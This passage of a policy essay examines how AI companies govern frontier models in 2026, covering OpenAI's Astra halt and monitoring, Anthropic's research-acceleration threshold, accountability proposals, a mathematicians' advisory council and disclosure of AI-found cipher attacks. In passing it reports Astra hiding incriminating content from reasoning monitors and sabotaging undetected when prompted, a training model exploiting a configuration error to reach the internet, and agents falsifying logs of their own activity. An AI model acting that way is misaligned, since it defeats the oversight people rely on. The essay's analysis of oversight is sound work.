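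Whether a mathematics-discovering system is reviewed can depend on where the company draws the line between research and internal use. OpenAI counts training, testing and using a model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) as research, and defines internal use as employees using the model for practical work. The Navier–Stokes run would probably have counted as research, because the model was still in training, so a review before internal use would not have applied to it. A company could cover such runs by requiring a review before anyone gives a model an important unsolved problem, whatever stage the model has reached.

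### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, before several of the changes described above. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the study held AI companies to the standards of industries with decades of practice. Even so, a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

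The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that copied the best of its peers would have reached 75%. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge to management, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Those on decision-making include whether each major risk has an owner and whether the company has set out how it decides to go ahead or stop. Companies can improve governance faster than risk analysis, because banks and airlines have already worked out how to separate those who take risks from those who check them, while some methods for measuring AI risks do not exist yet.

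Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or had a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and no other company scored above 25%. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

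The study scored what companies had written and warns that this may differ from what they do. A company may ignore a precise framework, or stop when it needs to under a vague one. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply one of its few precise rules.

### The Astra delay

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Mint reported that a White House official had confirmed that OpenAI told the administration about the delay.

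If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when OpenAI already suspected that Astra had reached it, the company still described the update as future work.

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and allowed other work to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further restrictions, which were partly a response to the Hugging Face attack in July. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score) on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

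It is debatable whether this followed the rule. OpenAI had so far concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and the rule allows work to resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the conditions for ending the halt after the halt should have begun, and it also judged whether it had met them. A rule like this can make a company pause and reconsider, but it does little to limit what the company then decides.

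Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks and to respect limits on its own actions. It moved Astra's training and testing to more isolated computers, giving priority to safety research, and encrypted the saved copies of the model. It also required Astra to pass an alignment test before employees could use it.

The company also extended its monitoring. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI reviewers. If the reviewers find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a good rule because the work stops if the teams are still unsure. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, about 20% as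 much as the activity it monitors.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reported that a limited set of organisations received it first, and that subscribers and software developers would get it within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

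Monitoring the model's written reasoning had become a weaker protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected, though this does not show that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI emphasised that Astra also behaved better, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags came from monitors that read the model's reasoning, however, some of the improvement could be concealment.

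OpenAI began the delay on a suspicion, before it had evidence that Astra had harmed anyone, and the delay lasted 27 days from the first announcement. The framework's repeated use of "may consider" gave little reason to expect that much. But the public had only two days to challenge the decision that the safeguards were adequate. Some outsiders had more time, since OpenAI's system card includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not name the person who decided, or mention whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

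The new requirements also had little to do with mathematics. The August safeguards limited which computers a model could reach, but not which problems people could give it. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, the same day it began training the model that proved the Navier–Stokes result, but it is not clear whether these were the same run.

### What should follow approval

An approval rests on evidence about one version of a model used in a particular way, so it should lapse if either changes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. For models covered by European law, the company must reconsider its report if further training changes what the model can do, a new use makes it riskier, or a serious incident occurs. Every six months,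 it must also consider whether its most capable models need an updated report. But it can skip the update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month, and a company that releases models quickly could often rely on this exception.

The owner of a system that discovers mathematics could require a new review when it trains a newer version, greatly increases the number of agents, or obtains a result close to something engineers already use. The Navier–Stokes run would have met the first two conditions, since OpenAI switched to a newer version partway through and used about a hundred times as many agents as on the Euler problem.

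Monitoring is useful only if somebody understands the warning in time. In May, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The company did much better on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. Bloomberg's mid-November report that training had only recently resumed does not fit that date, but OpenAI repeated the 11-day figure in November. The October manuscripts therefore probably came out just after the pause, not during it.

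OpenAI has since built a system called the Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own way to stop them. This is an improvement, but most of the delay will usually come before the order. At the average rate of the Navier–Stokes run, agents would produce about 25 million tokens a minute, or more than 400 million in the 18 minutes it took a person to start looking at the September breach. Stopping the agents then would not undo a discovery they had already made.

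### A trigger based on expected progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

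Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. Suppose the computing power a company uses and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Two years' progress in one would then be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. The threshold is therefore much harder to reach than it sounds, and doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily be enough.

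METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this question with access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

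Counting expected progress makes the trigger more useful. If only observed progress counted, Anthropic would have to wait for the acceleration to show up in finished models, and by then those models might already be helping to build stronger ones. But outsiders cannot easily check what a company expects. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore know that the company has met the threshold, but cannot tell whether it should have said so earlier.

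Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Its plans for this stage include keeping and analysing records of all critical development work, testing its models' alignment, researching much stronger security, and publishing Risk Reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is stricter on paper because it calls for a halt. It is easier for a company to keep a promise to produce evidence than a promise to stop, but evidence protects people only if someone is willing to act on it.

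A similar trigger could work for mathematics. A company could commit to a new review before using any version that it expects to solve twice the share of comparable problems that the last reviewed version solved. This would not measure danger directly, but it would prompt a review at a point the company had set in advance.

### Names, records and clocks

A review can be thorough and still leave nobody responsible for the result. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations lose control of AI by delegating one decision after another until nobody can refuse. It calls on each AI company to state publicly who can stop a system and who answers for approving it. A satisfactory answer would include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop procedure that the company has used or tested under independent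 observation. A company that has never tested its stop procedure could at least say so.

They also propose a written record for every important decision, begun before anyone acts on it. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and on what grounds, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Later, somebody would add what happened. The record would include early choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because these can settle the outcome long before the formal approval. If a manager overrode a warning, the public summary would name the manager. The objector's name would stay confidential, so that junior employees could object without being punished.

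OpenAI already has part of this. Its framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible and requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, but not to publish objections. If the company had published them, outsiders could have learned whether anyone opposed the release of Astra and what answer any objectors received.

If managers are named as responsible for a decision and expect blame for any bad outcome, they may reject every difficult project. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare naming them to publishing the death rates of surgeons' patients, which can lead surgeons to refuse the sickest. They therefore want reviewers to judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, rather than how it turned out.

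AI agents need a similar record because they may keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Under the proposal, each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. In a run with 10,000 agents, one entry could cover a whole group. It might allow the group to work on a single problem for a week without internet access, and require new approval before anyone moved the group to another problem or a newer model. A separate system would keep the log because agents in the July incident falsified records of their own activity.

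The most original proposal is to publish how long the company took to build each new system and how long an independent team took to check it. The team would have to define the review before starting it. Together, the two figures would show whether checking was falling behind, though neither would show that a system was safe. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI announced the theorem eleven days after it began training the model. A careful review of that model could easily have taken longer than the whole project.

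The delay grows if each review has to wait for the previous one. Suppose a company finishes a new version every 30 days, and its only review team takes 45 days to check each one. The second version waits 15 days for the team, so its review ends 60 days after it is ready. By the sixth version, the delay is 120 days, and the company has finished four newer versions by the time the review ends. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but the company would still finish a newer version before each review ended. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that pass from one version to the next "review debt". They want each company to announce in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

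A company could manipulate both figures, for example by starting the clock for building late or by defining the review narrowly. The authors acknowledge this and admit that no theory shows their measures would work. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea. Even so, the first step is easy to try, because a company can publish names and times without revealing how its models work or waiting for its rivals to do the same.

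### Insiders' knowledge and insiders' interests

Insiders have two large advantages over outsiders. They can see training records, failed experiments and the model's internal activity, and they can act at once, which an outside body that met once a month could not do. OpenAI was pausing work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, and an employee was reviewing the September breach within 18 minutes.

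However, insiders know more about the model than about what its results might affect. The engineers who trained it may not know which banks depend on a certain cipher, or whether a number theorist could turn a minor lemma into an attack. Their advantage over outsiders is therefore smaller when the decision is about a theorem than about a model that has escaped from its sandbox.

Insiders also have more to gain from going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale needs income from new models to meet them. That pressure can affect which test results even honest insiders find convincing, how much delay they think is reasonable, and whether they treat an ambiguous result as a warning. The rush to be first with mathematical results is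 another incentive.

Commercial interest can also favour caution, since a disaster would damage the company's reputation and might bring lawsuits. This may help explain why OpenAI delayed Astra. Commercial interest protects the public less when other people would bear most of the loss, as they would if a company published an attack on a widely used cipher.

A company could let any responsible employee stop a run immediately, because speed and inside knowledge matter most when something has to stop. It could also require the consent of someone without a financial stake before it resumes a run after a serious incident or publishes a potentially dangerous result, because financial interest does the most damage to approval decisions. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk comes closest to this because it requires the trust's approval, but it applies only when the company justifies its decision partly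 by comparing itself with others.

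## What an outside council can and cannot do

A company that wants consent from people with no financial stake can seek it from a supervising council, a standing group outside management that reviews the company's decisions. Some councils can block a decision, while others can only advise. The council most relevant to AI systems that discover mathematics is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which nine mathematicians formed in September 2026.

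After a group of Fields medallists criticised the industry's use of famous problems as tests, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board of its own. They declined, set up an independent group with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. One of its nine members, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be free to advise any company. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group.

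### Design choices

Whoever appoints a council can shape its advice by choosing its members. A company can appoint people who know its technology, but it can also choose people likely to agree with it and replace those who don't. OpenAI approached the first few members of AGMAI, and the members chose the rest. This makes them more independent of the company but gives them no mandate from other mathematicians, who had no vote. All nine are established researchers at well-known institutions in Europe or the United States. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and member, concedes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they "clearly don't form a representative sample". None of them is at the start of a career, although young mathematicians may lose most from the company's releases. A professional society could have held an election, but OpenAI wanted advice within weeks.

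AGMAI's members take no payment, and the institute provides legal, technical and communications support. A company that pays its advisers can stop paying them or hire them. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in comparable subjects, and that access to the systems may tempt academics even more than money. But volunteers have other jobs. Checking the October manuscripts that lack Lean code would take one full-time expert about eight years. If all nine members each spent one day a week on them, they would need more than four years.

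A council also has to see the evidence before the company acts. OpenAI's model had already solved more than 100 problems by the time the company sought AGMAI's help, so the group could not advise on whether to pose them. AGMAI's published terms give it no right to demand documents, test a model or question employees.

Employees who volunteer information may be taking a risk. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of passing on sensitive information without following the proper procedures. The alleged recipients included an outside review group. The researchers say they acted within their responsibilities. They worked on AI safety rather than mathematics, but any council that relies on staff to tell it what management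 has left out would need a protected way for them to do so.

AGMAI publishes its recommendations, and its members may comment on OpenAI's effect on mathematics without being asked. Hairer reports that the members have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements. This freedom matters a great deal to a group without formal power, because a company can ignore private advice without consequence. Publicity is less useful when the danger is secret. A member who learned that a company had found an attack on a cipher could not warn the public without also alerting attackers.

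OpenAI asked the group to assess new results and to advise on how to share them, on academic standards, and on the use of AI tools in research and learning. The request excluded how fast OpenAI should advance its own mathematical research. According to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), the company promised mathematicians "a voice in how we move forward", which is hard to reconcile with that exclusion. The agreed work covered publication much more clearly than training, the choice of problems, internal use or release of the model. The group was still free to offer advice that OpenAI had not asked for.

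AGMAI cannot block anything, and its terms leave responsibility for each decision with the company that makes it. In principle, this prevents a company from using the group's name as a seal of approval, but readers can easily mistake the group's involvement for approval. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the October breakthroughs as "confirmed" by the advisory group, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

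### The request to stop testing

On 29 September, eight days after announcing itself, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other researchers cannot use. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* describes the concern as a "two-tier system" in which companies get ahead of the rest of the field and cut mathematicians off from their own subject.

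OpenAI did not agree to this. A week later it said it would keep testing its most advanced models on problems in mathematics and other sciences, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had expanded its tests on open problems because its models had become too capable for the existing tests. This is reasonable, since a test cannot measure further improvement once a model answers every question correctly.

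Mathematicians who have solved a problem but not yet published the solution could offer the problem to companies as a test. Hairer and another AGMAI member, Nikhil Srivastava, helped to try this in February 2026 with *First Proof*, a set of ten research questions whose answers the organisers already knew. Such a test does not take a discovery away from anyone still working on the problem. But experts have to supply every question, and *First Proof* had only ten, compared with the 4,000 that OpenAI posed.

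A company could also end the two-tier system by giving everyone access. The mathematician Matteo Capucci welcomed the recommendations. In his summary, one of their later points is that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their strongest models (Capucci, 2026). However, this would let many more people choose which problems to pose, including problems close to cryptography. The fairest option for mathematicians could therefore increase the danger to everyone who relies on encryption. AGMAI's stated purpose is to serve mathematics and the mathematical community, so a company would also need advice from others before making that choice.

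### The rules for publication and OpenAI's response

The rest of the recommendations concern what a company should do if it tests such problems anyway. The group received more than 600 replies to a survey about OpenAI's September announcement, in which the company reported many results without details. The group says a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality is the largest share but not necessarily a majority, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

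The rules depend on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, they follow the usual customs of posting it online, submitting it to a journal and giving talks where colleagues can ask questions. If nobody understands the argument, no author can answer those questions, so AGMAI asks the company to provide more information about how the result arose and to help others understand it.

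In both cases, AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts promptly, a week after the recommendations appeared, but this left little time for the preparation they also request. AGMAI wants companies to formalise proofs as far as they can, but accepts earlier publication if formalisation would take too long, provided each paper clearly states how much a computer has checked. OpenAI released more than half of its manuscripts without Lean code but promised to add more formal proofs.

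The company is also supposed to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently. It should then have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI plans better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, which comes close to admitting that the October papers fell short.

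AGMAI recommends depositing papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change. OpenAI used a repository it controls on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where readers can follow the corrections. The company said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives.

The largest gap was in the information about how the model had produced each result. AGMAI asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. OpenAI did not publish the model's name or the prompts. Outsiders knew of the general instruction that most of the problems shared, but not the exact prompt for each one. OpenAI gave an average amount of computing but, as Engadget reported, no figures for individual problems. It summarised the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families.

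The prompts matter because one that suggests the right method leaves the model much less to discover than one that only states the problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, thinks people should treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model to replicate it. OpenAI may have withheld the prompts to keep its test questions out of later models' training data. That would be a reason to withhold the prompts for unsolved problems, but not for those whose solutions it had just published.

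OpenAI did better on disclosing failures. AGMAI asks any company that releases many results together to explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which made clear that the published successes were a selection. But readers cannot find the number of failures by subtracting 372 from 4,000, because, according to International Business Times, the company published only results it judged significant, and one family may answer more than one problem.

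Finally, AGMAI argues that a company which publishes results nobody understands has a duty to help pay for understanding them. Established nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money, rather than the company or AGMAI, because a company could otherwise steer mathematicians towards the results that make its model look best. The amount should depend on how important and complicated the results are. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences, which would help, but explaining hundreds of results could cost far more. If explaining each of the 372 families took one mathematician six months, at $150,000 a year, it would cost about $28 million.

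AGMAI's recommendations put the search for possible applications after release, as part of the work the company should support. That order suits most theorems, but if a result might weaken encryption, attackers could find the application first. The recommendations therefore do not replace a review for possible harm before publication.

### How much influence the group has had

OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, and its October release contained more information than its September announcement. The best sign of the group's influence is that OpenAI disclosed the number of problems posed, because a company would not normally advertise how often its model had failed. But OpenAI might have disclosed some of this anyway, and its refusal to stop testing shows that the group had little power when they disagreed about more than presentation.

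Hairer expected such difficulties. He acknowledged that companies could ignore the group or use its statements for publicity, but thought refusing to help would be worse. If mathematicians would not explain how to publish AI results properly, they could hardly complain when companies did it badly. Refusal would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. He had signed the Fields medallists' declaration, which called on companies to address the problems, and felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to one.

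These are good reasons for talking to OpenAI, but the company may not listen. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* raised the possibility that the group would serve as a public-relations shield. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi pointed out that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to teach it academic standards if it had been interested. He thought mathematicians should put their energy into organising themselves.

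After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, went further. It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the central premise of its advice, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026). AHM reportedly has 752 members, more than the number of replies behind AGMAI's recommendations, so its objection is hard to dismiss as the view of a few people. A boycott would put some pressure on OpenAI, but the company would still have its model, and its researchers would hear less criticism from outside.

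AGMAI took a middle position. In a statement on the evening of the release, it said the publication began the process of human understanding but did not complete it, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. The group does not appear to have published another set of recommendations by early December.

OpenAI soon departed from the advice again. In October it announced its Yang–Mills proof but withheld the argument, and let a "shepherding committee" of the five physicists checking the proof decide what to do with it. The committee had more power over the proof than AGMAI had over any of the 722 manuscripts. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London three days after the announcement felt that AI companies were not keeping their promises to be more transparent.

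Mathematicians have also begun to do more of what Buzzi suggested. In late October, 32 of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. The center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments reward people who explain AI-written proofs and place less weight on who proved a result first. It also calls for shared repositories and for lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians. Departments can change how they hire and promote people without a company's permission. If mathematicians build a good repository, OpenAI will have less reason to keep using its own.

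### Earlier corporate councils

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an AI ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it could meet or give any advice. The members' disagreements might have been useful in a working council, but Google had not won its employees' support for the choice of members, and it could close the council at will.

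Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, gave its ethics board more to do. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Three years later the company asked about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, for situations where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much broader plan to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

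The resignations drew attention to the dispute and probably made the plan harder to continue. But members can resign only once, and the company then loses the people most likely to object next time. A company can also stop following advice it once accepted. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition, six years after the board had advised against the technology. Mass resignation might embarrass OpenAI too, but AGMAI's members have less need to resign because they can already criticise the company publicly.

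Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board that began taking cases in 2020 and decides whether particular posts should stay on the company's platforms. Meta has promised to obey those decisions unless doing so would break the law, and initially put $130 million into a separate trust to pay for the board. But the board can only make recommendations on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure, but could not block them. A council for mathematics could end up in the same position if it could veto individual papers but had no say in what the company trained its models to do.

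### What a power to block would require

A council with a veto would need a legal basis that the company could not easily remove. The company could write the veto into its governing documents, or sign a contract that an outside institution could enforce in court. Either would have to specify who can change it. If management could abolish the council after an unwelcome decision, as Google was able to, members would know that using the veto might end the council.

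The veto would also have to apply before the company poses any problem close to a system in use, since its employees could not unlearn the answer. The company would need the council's approval again before publishing the answer or releasing the model. The council could leave most other mathematics alone, which would save time and limit the harm from wrong refusals.

Fixed deadlines would prevent either side from winning by delay. If the company had to give 14 days' notice before publishing a batch the size of the October release, ten full-time reviewers could spend just over an hour on each of the 722 manuscripts, enough to pick out papers that needed closer study but not to check them. The company could overwhelm the reviewers with papers if silence counted as approval, and the council could block everything by doing nothing if silence counted as refusal. A better rule would let the company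 publish any paper that nobody had flagged within 14 days, let any one member hold a paper for further study, and require a majority to refuse it permanently.

Reviewers would need access to the prompts, the model's reasoning, the Lean code and earlier failed attempts. They would also need secure computers to repeat tests, and employees would need permission to contact reviewers directly. To limit leaks, the council might give only a few members the full details of a dangerous result. Those members would have to explain enough for the others to vote.

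Employing thirty full-time staff for this work would cost $9 million a year, at $300,000 each including overheads. The Navier–Stokes run alone may have cost about as much. A company could afford this, but it should commit the money several years ahead, as Meta did through its trust, so that it could not cut the budget in response to a refusal.

A council with a veto would also need a different membership from AGMAI's. Eminent mathematicians can judge whether a theorem is important, but they may know no more than the company's engineers about which systems it could affect. Wood declined to comment on wider limits for the AI industry because she was "not expert enough" on AI systems in general. The council would need cryptographers, security engineers and people who could speak for the public. If a release would use up mathematicians' research problems but benefit patients or engineers, mathematicians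 with a veto might give too much weight to their own loss.

Members would have to answer for wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. They could publish their votes and reasons, after a delay if the details were dangerous, and an independent reviewer could examine the decisions each year. Members would also need legal protection, since a veto might cost the company a lot of money and few professors could afford to defend a lawsuit. But a council could block only the companies that had accepted its authority, so if it stopped OpenAI from giving its system a problem, Anthropic could still give the same problem to its own system unless it had also accepted that authority.

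## Deciding whether to publish a dangerous result

Cryptography is the clearest example of a field where a theorem can be dangerous in itself. Encryption and digital signatures depend on calculations that are believed to be hard to reverse, so publishing a fast way to reverse one would show people how to attack every system that relies on it.

Such a belief has already failed once. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that a quantum computer could efficiently break most public-key encryption in use today. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. Nobody has yet built one large enough to break this encryption, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already adopted standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures designed to resist both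 quantum and ordinary computers.

Replacing the old methods takes years. According to MeriTalk, a June 2026 memo gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and until 2035 to finish the rest. Replacement doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read later, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

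The quantum computing researcher Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until an attack becomes practical. Some secrets will be exposed if

x + y > z

For example, if medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs four years to change its systems, an attack that arrives within the next 24 years will expose some records that should still be private. Publishing a practical attack today would reduce z, the time until such an attack arrives, to zero.

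Most results in cryptography are much less dangerous than that. Knodel (2026) stresses in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a cipher. A new method may be faster than the old one and still take longer than the age of the universe. It may also work only on a weakened version of a cipher, or on a scheme that nobody has adopted. So before deciding whether to publish, a company needs to know whether the attack works at the sizes people use and whether anyone uses the scheme.

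### Information hazards and coordinated disclosure

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out the concept in a 2011 paper, distinguished detailed data, such as the genome of a deadly virus, from a general idea of what to try. Working code for an attack on a cipher is data in this sense. Announcing only that the cipher has a mathematical weakness conveys an idea, which can also be hazardous, much as a rumour alone was enough to set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

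Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The finder confirms the flaw, then privately sends the product's developers enough detail to reproduce it. They agree on a publication date, the developers distribute a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days, so that developers cannot postpone the fix indefinitely. A finder may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

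Even when a repair is available, publication can start a race between attackers and the people installing the repair. In October 2026, two security firms separately found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the web. The PHP developers issued emergency patches on 21 October, and The Free Press Journal reports that some organisations took their sites offline as attacks surged.

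Flaws in cryptography are harder to disclose safely because there may be no single developer to tell, and the fix is usually to switch to a different cipher. Banks, for instance, have to test any change with their payment processors. Whoever finds the flaw must either tell many organisations in advance, any of which could leak it, or leave most of them unprepared.

### July 2026: HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) that its designers had submitted to NIST as a possible post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find and test an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the estimated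 work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its original strength, which would have removed much of its appeal.

The second attack was on a weakened version of the cipher AES, which scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the standard ten. Researchers often study such versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. The model made the best attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would still have to get the target to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice.

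Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It consulted academics on whether the findings were correct and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published both papers and announced the attack to NIST's public mailing list. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Anthropic describes consulting others but does not mention needing consent from anyone outside the company, so the decision was apparently its own.

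This was the easiest of the year's decisions because neither result affected a system in use, and little went wrong. Checking was the weak point. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If the attack had worked on all ten rounds, the company would have spent that month unable to confirm a possibly catastrophic result. For a cipher in use, it would be better to show an unconfirmed attack to a few specialists immediately. They could check it faster, and defenders would have more time to respond if it proved correct.

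The publication also created a risk beyond HAWK and AES, because anyone with access to a comparable model could learn from it that such attacks were feasible for about $100,000. Anthropic released some of its prompts and part of the model's reasoning, and revealed that the person who directed the work on HAWK was not an expert in lattice cryptography. It had a good reason to do so, since defenders also needed to know that such attacks were feasible. Anthropic also warned that researchers should decide how to respond before a model found a weakness with immediate consequences.

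### November 2026: the lattice papers

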